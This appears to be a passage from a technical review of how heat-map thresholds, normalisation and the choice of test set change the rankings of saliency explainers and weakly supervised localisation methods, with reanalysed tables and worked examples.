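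For each type of annotation, the mean z-scores of the four explainers add up to zero, apart from rounding, so they show how each explainer scored relative to the others. Sorting them gives a ranking. The table shows the rankings for ordinary region outlines. The rankings and tau values are calculated from the paper's z-scores.

| Dataset | Annotated test items | Order, soft scores | Order, hard scores | Kendall's tau |
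|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | 140 | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Saliency | the same | 1 |
| BRISC2025 | 1,000 | Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM, Saliency, Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Saliency, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 |
| 3D shapes | 210 | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Saliency | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Saliency | 0.33 |
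| MosMed | 50 | Saliency, Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM | Saliency, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 |

The top-ranked explainer changes between the soft and hard scores on BRISC2025 and on the 3D shapes. On BRISC2025, Guided Grad-CAM leads Grad-CAM by 1.23 to 0.14 on the soft scores but trails it by 0.29 to 1.21 on the hard ones. On MosMed, Integrated Gradients falls from second place on the soft scores to last on the hard ones, but the bottom three explainers are within 0.14 of each other there, and only 50 scans have annotations.

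Karagoz and colleagues also scored the heat maps against boxes, boundaries and single points, all derived from the same outlines. Four datasets and four types of annotation give 16 comparisons between soft and hard rankings. The top-ranked method changes in nine of them, and the average tau is 0.50. The lowest tau, −0.33, is for boundaries on the 3D shapes, where Integrated Gradients falls from first to last.

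The paper itself reports Kendall values of 0.67 for the 2D shapes, 0.42 for BRISC2025, 0.42 for the 3D shapes and −0.17 for MosMed. These values measure agreement between rankings of the four annotation types within each explainer (whether Grad-CAM, for example, does relatively better against boxes or against points), not between rankings of the explainers. MosMed has the lowest agreement in these figures, but for the order of explainers, averaged over the four annotation types, agreement is lowest for the 3D shapes (0.17, against 0.42 for MosMed).

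These comparisons do not isolate the threshold, because the soft and hard formulas differ in other ways too. The hard pointing game uses no mask, while the soft version weights every pixel by a power of its value. The hard Hausdorff distance is the worst case over both directions, while the soft version is a weighted distance in one direction. Grad-CAM's hard score on BRISC2025 includes a z-score of 1.50 on the pointing game, the highest possible with four explainers, so part of its rise to first place may not come from thresholding. The results show that the ranking depends on the choice between soft and hard scores, but not how much of that is due to the 10% cut.

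### Ten levels of the top-k rule

The sweep over k does isolate the cut. Karagoz and colleagues recomputed the hard scores with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of pixels. For each combination of explainer, annotation and score, they measured the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the ten results. The pointing game was the least sensitive to k and the Hausdorff distance the most. IoU and the energy-based score came in between. (The appendix tables label the pointing game "High" in this column, which there means high robustness.)

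By its formula, the pointing game score should not depend on k, but on the brain scans it stabilized only at k values of 15% to 30% for most combinations. Comparisons of the other scores' spread depend partly on their units. IoU can't exceed 1, whereas a Hausdorff distance is a length with no fixed upper limit, so its interquartile range will usually be wider unless the researcher rescales it first.

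Karagoz and colleagues also found that scores against point annotations were more stable than scores against regions or boundaries. IoU against points hardly moves because it is close to zero throughout. In the 2D images, a point annotation is a disk with a radius of two pixels, or about 13 pixels. The top 1% of a 224 by 224 image is about 500 pixels, so IoU against one such disk can't exceed 0.026, and at the top 10% it can't exceed 0.003.

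A second measure in the paper, the stability onset, needs even more caution. It is the lowest k from which a score stays close to its value at k = 100%, where every explainer's mask is the whole image and all four get the same IoU. For Grad-CAM on the 2D shapes, IoU reaches this plateau only at 90%. An evaluator who chose a k in the "stable" range to be safe would get masks so large that they barely distinguish one explainer from another.

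An early plateau can also signal a problem with the thresholding. For Integrated Gradients on the 3D shapes, IoU against the region outlines has already plateaued at 20%, which would make sense if most of the heat map is exactly zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the reference, so an empty background that matches the reference gets a value of zero. Once k exceeds the share of non-zero voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels), the cutoff value falls to zero, and code that keeps all tied values would select the whole volume. If some objects fill less than 10% of their volume, the same effect might partly explain why Integrated Gradients falls from first to third under hard scoring. The published tables are not enough to confirm this.

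Those tables give the spread and plateau of each explainer's curve but do not rank the explainers at each k. They therefore show that the hard scores depend on k, but not at which k two explainers swap ranks.

### Natural images and vision transformers

Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover everyday photographs or transformers, which are networks built on attention instead of convolution. Those described here either report results at a single threshold or vary the threshold in a way that can't show whether the ranking of explanations changes.

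*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, an explainer for vision transformers that keeps negative values as well as positive ones. With min-max normalisation and a threshold of t = 0.5, BiCAM had the highest IoU on ImageNet (0.54) and the highest recall (0.93), but lower precision than AGCAM, a rival explainer. The paper attributes the lower precision to the signed values spreading the mask over more of the image. When a signed map is min-max normalised, pixels with little or no importance may also pass a threshold of 0.5. High recall with lower precision suggests that many masks were larger than the object. A higher t would shrink the masks, and BiCAM's lead might grow or disappear.

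Keak compared Grad-CAM and LIME on photographs from 43 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-18 and keeping the top 20% of pixels as each mask. Grad-CAM scored 0.375 and LIME 0.288 when Keak compared the masks with the annotated boxes pixel by pixel. The scores were 0.592 and 0.553 when Keak first drew a box around each mask. The thesis mentions tests of other thresholds on a small subset but reports results only for 20%. Its class-by-class scores show that the step after the threshold also matters. LIME beat Grad-CAM in one class on the pixel comparison but in 16 on the box comparison, although the masks were the same. Some of these classes have only about ten photographs, so a win in any one class is weak evidence, but the difference between one and 16 is hard to attribute to chance.

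In *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025), which explains a network that outlines foot ulcers, a soft and a hard score rank two explainers in opposite orders. Grad-CAM had 87% of its energy inside the wound, against 10% for attention rollout, which traces attention through a transformer's layers. But attention rollout had the higher thresholded IoU, 0.053 against 0.011. Since most of Grad-CAM's energy was inside the wound, its low IoU probably means that only a few pixels passed the threshold, making its masks far smaller than the wounds. A lower threshold might well have reversed the IoU ranking. Both IoU scores are too low for either explainer's outline to be usable at this threshold.

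Two other papers varied the threshold without testing its effect on the ranking. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) used the tumour outline to choose the best percentile for each brain scan. The best cut ranged from the 71st to the 96th percentile, keeping between 29% and 4% of the pixels. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, came first with a mean IoU of 0.259, while Grad-CAM (0.157) and Score-CAM (0.155) were almost tied. The paper doesn't rank the three at a common percentile, so it is unclear whether this order depends on the tuning.

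*Inter- and Intra-image Refinement for Few Shot Segmentation* (2025) used heat maps as one step in a system that learns to outline new kinds of object from a few examples. It compared five explainers in one experiment and several thresholds in another. It did not run every explainer at every threshold, so its results cannot show whether the threshold changes the explainers' ranking. They suggest that the threshold was at least as important as the explainer. The system's final IoU ranged from 71.36 to 72.20 across the five explainers, a difference of 0.84 points, while an adaptive threshold gave 71.01, which is 1.19 points below the best explainer's score.

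### Other models and other annotations

Aksoy used one network, and Karagoz and colleagues used one per dataset. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) suggests that this is a serious limit. It tested 13 explainers on eight networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For six of the explainers, it reports the share of energy inside a pixel-accurate outline, a score that needs no threshold. Grad-CAM ranked first of the six on Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, with a score of 0.51. It ranked last on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a cheaper form of attention across the whole image, with 0.27. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, calculated from the paper's scores, is −0.20. This is one of the sharper contrasts in the paper, but the change is much larger than the one Aksoy found between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. A sweep on one network can show that the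 threshold matters for that network, but the explainers may rank differently on another.

Even within one network, the result can depend on the choice of layer. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, but Aksoy applied it to an earlier one that kept its ImageNet weights while the final block was trained to recognise melanoma. This may have lowered Grad-CAM's scores at every threshold.

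The type of annotation can also change which method ranks first. On the 2D shapes, with the same heat maps and the top 10% of pixels selected each time, Integrated Gradients scores highest against region outlines, Grad-CAM against boxes, and Guided Grad-CAM against boundaries. Aksoy used only lesion outlines, so we can't tell from the skin study whether XRAI would also score highest against boxes.

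## Published comparisons scored again with tuned thresholds

Aksoy and Karagoz and colleagues made new heat maps for their sweeps. Other researchers have taken methods with published scores and tested whether their ranking holds when each method gets its own threshold. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi found that which of six explainers scored best depended on the type of threshold rule. In 2020, Choe and colleagues retrained six methods for locating objects, gave each its best threshold, and found almost none of the progress that earlier papers had reported. Their study also changed several other conditions, so the threshold explains only part of that result.

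### Six explainers under three rules

Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes from heat maps on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the share of boxes that failed at δ = 0.5. In a grid search on held-out images, they tried thresholds based on energy shares and multiples of the mean, as well as the fixed values given earlier.

Three of the explainers are new here. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. Excitation backprop also passes a class signal backwards, multiplying it by each layer's activations. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the class score drops. The table gives the error rate in per cent, with the chosen setting in brackets.

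| Explainer | Fixed value | Share of energy | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 44.0 (0.10) | 43.1 (0.95) | 43.2 (0.5) |
| Plain gradient | 46.0 (0.25) | 43.9 (0.10) | 41.7 (5.0) |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 (0.15) | 38.7 (0.60) | 39.0 (1.5) |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 (0.30) | 48.0 (0.70) | 47.5 (1.0) |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 (0.05) | 47.0 (0.30) | 42.0 (4.5) |
| Occlusion | 51.2 (0.30) | 49.4 (0.55) | 48.6 (1.0) |

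The learned mask, which is Fong and Vedaldi's own method, ranks first with a fixed value, second with the energy rule and fourth with the mean rule. Excitation backprop moves from third to first under the other two rules. Kendall's tau, calculated from these error rates, is 0.60 between the fixed-value and energy rankings and 0.33 between the fixed-value and mean rankings. With 50,000 photographs, an error rate near 45% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The 0.1-point gap between plain gradients and excitation backprop with a fixed value is therefore within sampling error. The change of leader is well outside it, since the learned mask leads excitation backprop by 2.1 points with a fixed value and trails it by 4.4 with the energy rule.

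Changing the threshold rule helps some explainers much more than others. Switching from the fixed-value rule to the mean rule lowers guided backpropagation's error by 8.2 points but Grad-CAM's by only 0.6. This is probably because gradient maps contain isolated extreme pixels, which can shift a fixed cut on a normalised map but barely affect the mean. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so they have less of this problem.

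The ranking therefore still depended on the type of threshold rule, even after the level was tuned for each explainer. The learned mask's best energy share, 0.95, was the highest value in the search grid, so a finer search near 1 might have lowered its error.

### The thresholds behind object localisation scores

The larger re-scoring concerns weakly supervised object localisation, which means finding an object with a classifier trained only on image labels such as "duck". CAM is the usual starting point, and most later methods, such as HaS and ACoL, keep its way of making the heat map but change the training. These comparisons therefore rank training methods rather than explainers, but they turn heat maps into boxes in the same way.

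Besides HaS, ACoL and CutMix, Choe and colleagues examined two more methods. Self-produced guidance (SPG) trains extra branches of the network on foreground and background masks that it derives from its own heat maps. The attention-based dropout layer (ADL) hides the strongest regions of an internal layer during training. Choe and colleagues looked up the threshold and normalisation for each method, in the paper and in the released code:

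| Method | In the paper | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.2, max | 0.2, max |
| HaS | same as CAM, varies with the network | same as CAM |
| ACoL | same as CAM | unknown, min-max |
| SPG | grid search | unknown, min-max |
| ADL | not discussed | 0.2, min-max, varies with the network |
| CutMix | 0.15, max | 0.15, min-max |

Developers also chose their thresholds in different ways. The HaS paper describes choosing a threshold by looking at a few example results, and some other papers compared settings on the test images. A gain over CAM could therefore come from a better heat map, a better-suited threshold, or more use of location labels.

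### MaxBoxAcc, MaxBoxAccV2 and PxAP

To take the threshold out of the comparison, Choe and colleagues proposed scores that use the whole range of t. The first, MaxBoxAcc, is box accuracy at each method's oracle threshold:

MaxBoxAcc = max over t of BoxAcc(t, 0.5)

The box surrounds the largest connected piece of the mask.

MaxBoxAccV2 is the revised version, with the best-matching box and three IoU acceptance levels:

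MaxBoxAccV2 = average over δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of [max over t of BoxAcc(t, δ)]

Because the maximum is inside the average, the best t can differ from one δ to the next. Suppose a method has these box IoUs on four images, and each mask has only one piece:

| Threshold | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| t = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

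At δ = 0.5, two boxes pass with t = 0.2 and three pass with t = 0.4, so MaxBoxAcc is 0.75. At δ = 0.3, three boxes pass with either threshold. At δ = 0.7, one box passes with t = 0.2 and none with t = 0.4. MaxBoxAccV2 is therefore (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. Using either threshold at all three levels would give an average of 0.50, so MaxBoxAccV2 can be higher than the average for any single threshold.

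Where a dataset has pixel-level outlines, Choe and colleagues use pixel average precision (PxAP). It starts from the precision and recall of the mask at each threshold, counted over the pixels of all images together. The evaluator lowers t step by step and, at each step, multiplies the current precision by the increase in recall:

PxAP = Σ precision(tₗ) × [recall(tₗ) − recall(tₗ₋₁)]

In the ten-pixel heat map from the first section, the first two pixels are both on the object, and each adds 1 × 0.2. The third is background, so it adds nothing to recall but lowers the precision of later steps. The remaining object pixels add 0.75 × 0.2, 0.80 × 0.2 and 0.83 × 0.2, for a total of 0.88. The journal version computes PxAP for each class and calls the average mPxAP.

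PxAP depends only on the order of the pixels when it is computed for a single image, but for a whole dataset it also depends on normalisation, because pooling compares values from different images at the same threshold t. For example, a background pixel at 0.6 in one heat map ranks above an object pixel at 0.5 in another.

### What became of the published gains

Choe and colleagues retrained all six methods with three networks (VGG, Inception and ResNet) on three datasets: ImageNet, the CUB bird photographs, and a 100-class subset of OpenImages with pixel masks. The table gives CAM's average score over the nine combinations and each other method's difference from CAM in percentage points. The conference version uses MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and CUB, and PxAP for OpenImages. The journal version uses MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet, and mPxAP for CUB and OpenImages.

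| Method | Conference, min-max | Journal, min-max | Journal, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (score) | 63.8 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| HaS | +0.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 | −5.4 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

No method improves on CAM by more than 0.2 points on average. The conference paper calls the field's recent improvements "illusory", while the journal version says more cautiously that they may be overestimated.

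Individual results differ by more than the averages, in both directions. On CUB in the conference version, HaS scored 5.2 points above CAM with VGG and 4.4 points below it with Inception. The order of the six methods is also unstable, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.20 between the conference ranking and the journal ranking with min-max normalisation (calculated from the table). Both versions score each method at its best threshold or across all thresholds, so something other than the threshold must explain the remaining changes. One possible cause is the choice of training checkpoint. The conference version used the checkpoint with the best localisation on held-out images, while the journal version used the last one, because localisation fluctuated so much early in training that its peaks were partly noise.

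Both versions open with the field's most impressive published gains, from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. These figures are hard to compare with the new scores because they measure top-1 localisation, which also requires the right class, and may not come from the same network. The papers' lists of published results include neither the 62.3% nor the 43.6%. The 49.4% is listed under CAM on ResNet, and the 48.7% under ADL on Inception.

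On CUB, ADL's ranking against CAM depends on whether the score requires correct classification. In the conference version's reruns, ADL scored below CAM on top-1 localisation, which does require it, for all three networks, even with the best threshold for each. ADL beat CAM for all three on MaxBoxAcc, which ignores classification. With VGG, ADL scored 39.2 to CAM's 45.8 on top-1 localisation, and 75.6 to CAM's 71.1 on MaxBoxAcc. Choe and colleagues attribute ADL's low top-1 result, 13 points below the published one for VGG, to their shorter training, which reduced its classification accuracy.

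### How much of the change comes from the threshold

The old and new evaluations are most directly comparable for SPG and CAM on ImageNet with Inception. Both measure box accuracy at δ = 0.5 without requiring correct classification. The published scores were 64.7 for SPG and 62.7 for CAM, a gap of 2.0 points. In the new evaluation they were 65.5 and 65.3, a gap of 0.2. Choe and colleagues say both scores may have risen because the new evaluation used the best thresholds. CAM gained 2.6 points and SPG only 0.8, which would be expected if the old threshold had suited CAM less well.

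But retraining could also have produced this pattern. Choe and colleagues used the same number of training epochs and batch size for every method. They report that these two settings alone can change MaxBoxAcc by about 10 points, which is five times the published gap between SPG and CAM.

They also gave every method the same number of images with location labels for choosing its other settings. This was 10 per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they tried 30 random settings and kept the one that localised best on these images. Earlier papers had used different amounts of location supervision, some of it from the test set. A method that had benefited more from this supervision would lose part of its advantage under the new protocol, regardless of its threshold. Choe and colleagues list four reasons for the discrepancy: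 the classification requirement, normalisation and thresholding, the amount of location supervision, and the training settings. They do not estimate how much each contributed.

The direct evidence on the threshold comes from curves of the retrained models' box accuracy at each t, with the models kept the same. The best t varies widely between datasets and networks, and on ImageNet also between methods, but the peak accuracies differ much less. Choe and colleagues conclude that with a fixed t, a method can appear to improve without producing better heat maps. They show the best thresholds only as points on the curves, without giving the values, and do not rank the methods at t = 0.2. Such a ranking would have shown how much of CAM's disadvantage came from the threshold alone.

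### Normalisation can still change the winner

The journal version also reports results with max instead of min-max normalisation, and concludes that both lead to the same conclusions. This holds for the main finding, that no method beats CAM by much on average, but the ranking on CUB changes considerably. With min-max normalisation, CAM has the highest mPxAP of the six methods, 1.0 point ahead of CutMix. With max normalisation, it falls to fourth, behind CutMix (by 1.1 points), HaS (0.5) and SPG (0.2). Kendall's tau between the two rankings, calculated from the reported averages, is 0.20.

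These gaps are small, but they fit the results of Kim and colleagues, who also found that HaS overtook CAM on CUB after a switch to max normalisation. They attributed this to small areas of exceptionally low values. They report that their own normalisation method, IVR, handles such areas, as max normalisation does, and produces tight boxes.

A method whose heat maps often contain such areas will gain more from max normalisation than one whose maps rarely do. Evaluators who report a threshold-independent score must therefore still state which normalisation they used and, on a dataset like CUB, should ideally test both.

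### Gradient explainers under the same protocol

The conference version left out gradient explainers. For the journal version, Choe and colleagues scored six of them on OpenImages, using the networks they had already trained for CAM. Each explainer uses plain or guided gradients, either alone, with SmoothGrad or with Integrated Gradients. The table gives the mPxAP of each.

| Explainer | VGG | Inception | ResNet |
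|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, plain | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, guided | 54.5 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
| Plain gradient | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Guided gradient | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| SmoothGrad, plain | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 |
| SmoothGrad, guided | 43.2 | 47.8 | 43.7 |

CAM scores highest on every network, and plain Integrated Gradients is second on average. SmoothGrad scores lower than the untreated gradient in all six comparisons. On ResNet, both SmoothGrad versions score below the Gaussian bump, which ignores the photograph and scores 46.7. But in Aksoy's study of skin lesions, averaging over noisy copies improved Integrated Gradients, so whether this averaging helps may depend on the images or on the explainer it modifies.

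The averages in the journal version's text don't match those in its table. For plain SmoothGrad, the text gives an average of 49.6 and the table gives 44.4, but the table's three entries average 45.7. CAM, Integrated Gradients and the untreated plain gradient rank in the same order either way, but the exact order at the bottom of the ranking is unreliable.

Choe and colleagues also smoothed the gradient maps with a strong Gaussian blur, because the raw maps were noisy and peaked. They chose the blur width on held-out images, where more blur improved localisation up to a point. The ranking therefore applies to blurred heat maps and might differ for unblurred ones. The experiment also has no fixed-threshold results, so it can't show whether a threshold of 0.2 or 0.5 would have changed the ranking.

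### Later papers and the source of the tuned threshold

Some later methods did improve on CAM under the new scores. In *MinMaxCAM*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) adjusted the weights that combine CAM's grids so that the heat map covers the object but not the background. They followed Choe and colleagues' protocol, with about 100 thresholds between 0 and 1. With VGG, their method beat CAM on MaxBoxAcc by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 12.8 on CUB. On MaxBoxAccV2, the CUB gain was only 6.5 points. With ResNet on CUB, HaS scored 0.1 points higher than their method on MaxBoxAcc but 2.6 points lower on MaxBoxAccV2, so the ranking of two methods can also depend on which threshold-independent score is used.

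Other papers used the best threshold but not the rest of the protocol. In *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared their method with an earlier transformer-based one in pictures that use each method's optimal threshold. They reported box accuracy for the correct class and kept the best-performing models. They describe training and evaluation images but no separate set for this choice.

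Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, note that recent work still used the test set for validation, citing the public code of SAT, a transformer-based method from 2023. They also object to the Choe protocol, which takes its best threshold from the test annotations. To measure the effect, they trained eight methods and compared thresholds chosen on the test set with thresholds chosen on separate validation images. They then replaced the hand-drawn validation boxes with automatic ones from three sources. One source, selective search, merges similar image patches into candidate objects without training. On CUB, its boxes had an average IoU of only 0.40 with the hand-drawn ones.

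The table shows MaxBoxAcc on CUB for six of the methods. NL-CCAM combines the heat maps of many classes. For each column, the model was chosen using the validation boxes named there. Where the column says "validation t", the threshold was also chosen using those boxes.

| Method | Hand-drawn, test t | Hand-drawn, validation t | Selective search, test t | Selective search, validation t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
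| SAT | 91.33 | 90.86 | 91.33 | 28.04 |
| ADL | 75.83 | 72.73 | 32.08 | 22.21 |
| HaS | 75.49 | 74.68 | 72.69 | 22.43 |
| ACoL | 74.64 | 73.50 | 56.04 | 27.85 |
| CAM | 70.40 | 69.20 | 61.20 | 22.79 |
| NL-CCAM | 65.58 | 62.44 | 45.97 | 31.89 |

With hand-drawn boxes, choosing t on the validation images instead of the test set lowers the scores by 0.5 to 3.1 points. ADL drops from second to fourth, and the other methods keep their relative order. On ImageNet, the scores of the same six methods fall by less than 0.7 points and the order doesn't change. Choosing the best threshold on the test set therefore inflates the scores only slightly when good validation boxes are available.

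With selective search, the threshold has a far larger effect. SAT falls from 91.33 to 28.04, and NL-CCAM moves from fifth to first, although its score also drops. Kendall's tau between the last two columns is 0.07, so the two rankings are almost unrelated. A threshold tuned to poor boxes can therefore badly distort a comparison, and the scores here are too low to justify preferring NL-CCAM. Boxes from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, were much closer to the hand-drawn ones, with an average IoU of 0.69. When these boxes were used for both choices, CAM still scored 67.98 and SAT 89.93.

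The choice of model can matter as much as a badly tuned threshold. CAM's score on CUB fell from 70.40 to 29.37 when Murtaza and colleagues chose its model by classification accuracy on the validation images instead of by hand-drawn boxes, although their table lists a test-set threshold in both cases. Localisation on CUB peaked early in training and then declined while classification was still improving, so the model that classified best localised poorly.

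## Thresholds in tests on the model's own output, and selective choice of settings

The quality of the boxes that researchers used for tuning limited the quality of the thresholds in the last section. Some tests need no boxes or outlines. The evaluator thresholds the heat map, keeps or deletes the selected pixels, and reruns the model to check whether it gives the same class. The threshold t still matters because it determines which part of the image the model receives.

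### The saliency metric

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, proposed a score that later papers call the saliency metric. It is based on the smallest region that is enough on its own for a confident classification. The evaluator draws the tightest rectangle around all the pixels above t, crops the image to it, stretches the crop to the model's input size, and records the probability of the class:

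s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the crop's share of the image area, p is the class probability and the logarithm is natural. Lower scores are better. Dabkowski and Gal crop the image instead of blacking out the rest because the shape of a mask can itself change the model's output. The floor of 0.05 keeps very small crops from producing unstable scores.

Suppose two heat maps, D and E, of the same photograph give these crops:

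| Heat map | t | Crop area | Class probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.81 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.46 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.80 | −1.61 |

D wins at t = 0.3 because its crop is smaller than E's and the model is almost as confident on it. At t = 0.7, D's crop is still smaller, but it no longer contains something the model relies on, so E wins.

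The rectangle has to contain every pixel above t, so a few stray pixels can change the score a lot. Suppose the object's pixels fit in a crop of 20% of the image, and two background pixels in opposite corners have the value 0.4. The crop is 20% of the image at t = 0.5 and the whole image at t = 0.3. If the class probability is 0.9 both times, the score rises from −1.50 to 0.11, while the same two pixels would hardly change an IoU.

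On ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal report a saliency metric of 0.318 for their own explainer, a network trained to produce heat maps directly. Excitation backprop scored 0.415, plain gradients 0.451, and the annotators' boxes 0.284. The paper gives t = 0.5 for its localisation test but no threshold for the saliency metric. The small gap between excitation backprop and plain gradients could therefore depend on the unreported threshold.

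*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) objects that a heat map covering a whole dog scores worse than one covering only its face, because the face is enough for the classifier. The objection is fair if the aim is to find the whole dog, but not if it is to find the smallest sufficient region. If the face has the highest values in the first map, raising the threshold t shrinks that map's crop to the face too, so the difference in score also depends on t.

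### Twenty thresholds for each image

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, set a separate saliency-metric threshold for each explainer, choosing the fraction of the heat map's maximum that scored best on 1,000 held-out images. LIME removes a patch by greying it out, while their variant, LIME-G, fills it with plausible background from an inpainting model, a network that completes missing parts of pictures. The two explainers performed about equally well on this metric.

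Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, returned to the comparison with a newer inpainting model and called the resulting method LILI. They also enlarged the removed patches by 0, 3, 5 or 8 pixels, because traces left at a patch's edge can let the inpainting model redraw the object. They tested nine variants on 100 ImageNet photographs, with four versions each of LILI and LIME-G and one of LIME.

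The paper computed the saliency metric at 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the heat map's maximum, and kept only the lowest (best) score for each image. This needs no annotations, but a map with one good crop and 19 poor ones scores as well as a map whose crops are all good. The paper gives no ranking at individual thresholds, so its results can't show whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

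The order depends on how the 100 scores are summarised. The table shows four of the nine variants, with their ranks among all nine in brackets.

| Variant | First quartile | Median | Mean | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILI, 3 pixels | −2.427 (tied 2) | −2.011 (1) | −1.816 (1) | −1.357 (1) |
| LILI, 0 pixels | −2.410 (5) | −1.981 (2) | −1.766 (2) | −1.159 (6) |
| LIME-G, 0 pixels | −2.387 (6) | −1.774 (7) | −1.637 (8) | −1.013 (9) |
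| LIME | −2.308 (9) | −1.756 (8) | −1.625 (9) | −1.188 (4) |

LIME ranks last of the nine variants by the mean but fourth by the third quartile, which reflects the images with worse scores. Among the three variants without enlarged patches, it ranks last by the mean and first by the third quartile. Across all nine, Kendall's tau, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.83 between the mean and median rankings but only 0.39 between the mean and third-quartile rankings.

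The differences are also small for a sample of 100 images. The best and worst means are 0.19 apart, while the middle half of each variant's scores spans more than 1. LILI had four versions and LIME only one, so the best LILI score is more likely to be low by luck. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that scores of this kind can be statistically unreliable, which makes rankings based on them hard to trust.

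### Keeping enough pixels to preserve the model's confidence

Another rule lets the model's output set the size of the mask. The evaluator ranks the pixels by their heat-map values and restores them in that order, with the rest of the image hidden. The mask is complete when the model returns its original class with at least a share γ of its original confidence:

k(γ) = smallest k for which the class is unchanged and p(top k pixels) ≥ γ × p(whole image)

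This is a top-k rule with a separate k for each image, so rescaling a heat map without changing the pixel order has no effect. The evaluator can compare explainers by the number of pixels they need. But γ is also a threshold, and its value can also change the ranking of the explainers.

Suppose the model's confidence in the whole image is 0.80. With the first explainer, the top 10% of pixels give a confidence of 0.45 and the top 20% give 0.75. With the second, the top 10% give 0.35 and the top 15% give 0.74. Suppose also that the evaluator tries only these sizes. At γ = 0.5, the required confidence is 0.40, and the first explainer ranks higher because it needs 10% of the pixels while the second needs 15%. At γ = 0.9, the required confidence is 0.72, and the second ranks higher because it still needs 15% while the first needs 20%.

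Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, use a closely related definition: a set of pixels that preserves the class and has no smaller subset that does. The "threshold" in their results is the confidence level γ, not a heat-map value, and they set it to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At γ = 0, only the class has to stay the same. Another setting, τ, controls which internal activations the method switches off near a hidden region. It isn't the heat-map threshold either, and it is 0 in every experiment.

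The paper compares ways of hiding pixels, but its appendix also lets us compare explainers. The next table gives the average percentage of the image kept for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with hidden pixels set to the "max" masking value. ReX is an explainer based on a formal theory of causation.

| Explainer | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 21.84 | 16.12 | 12.60 | 10.56 | 7.92 | 6.97 |
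| LIME | 38.22 | 32.93 | 29.01 | 23.51 | 20.03 | 19.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.41 | 39.30 | 30.54 | 22.22 | 15.17 | 12.10 |

ReX needs the fewest pixels at every γ. LIME needs fewer than Grad-CAM at γ = 0.5 and above, but more at 0.3 and below. The appendix covers three networks and seven ways of hiding pixels on this dataset. In eight of these 21 combinations, the ranking of at least two explainers reverses as γ varies (counted from the reported averages). Most of these reversals are much smaller than the one in the table, and each average comes from at most 150 images.

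Mask size also depends on how pixels are hidden. On the same network at γ = 0.9, Grad-CAM's average mask covers 51.4% of the image when hidden pixels are set to the "max" value, but 27.5% when they are set to zero. A smaller mask isn't necessarily better. Chanchal and colleagues introduce a method that switches off the network's activations for the hidden region instead of changing its pixels. For ReX on this network, the method gives larger masks than any of the four fixed masking values, but the network more often assigns the selected pixels the same class when they are pasted onto other backgrounds.

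### Choosing settings to favour one explainer

These reversals are a source of error, but an author who knows about them could also exploit them by reporting only a setting that favours the author's own method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far results can be manipulated this way.

Their test is a deletion score, measured as the area under the curve of the model's output. A lower score is better, because removing the most important pixels first should make the output drop quickly. They varied three settings:

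- the number of pixels removed at each step (three values)
- what replaces them (two kinds of random noise, or blur)
- whether the heat map is normalised first

This gives 18 combinations of settings, all based on common practice. A heat-map threshold was not among them. The test eventually removes every pixel and never forms a single mask, so the study is evidence about selective choice of settings in general, not about t.

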